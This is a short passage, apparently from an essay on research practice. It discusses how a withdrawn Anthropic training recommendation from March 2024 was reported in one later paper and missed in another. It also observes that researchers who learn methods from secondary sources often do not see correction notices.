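The training advice that Anthropic's team withdrew in March 2024 is a better comparison, since those pages do have prominent notices. The results there were also mixed. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* reported the change, but *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* didn't, perhaps because its authors never opened the original page. Many researchers learn a method from someone else's paper or code, where they won't see a notice posted on the original page.
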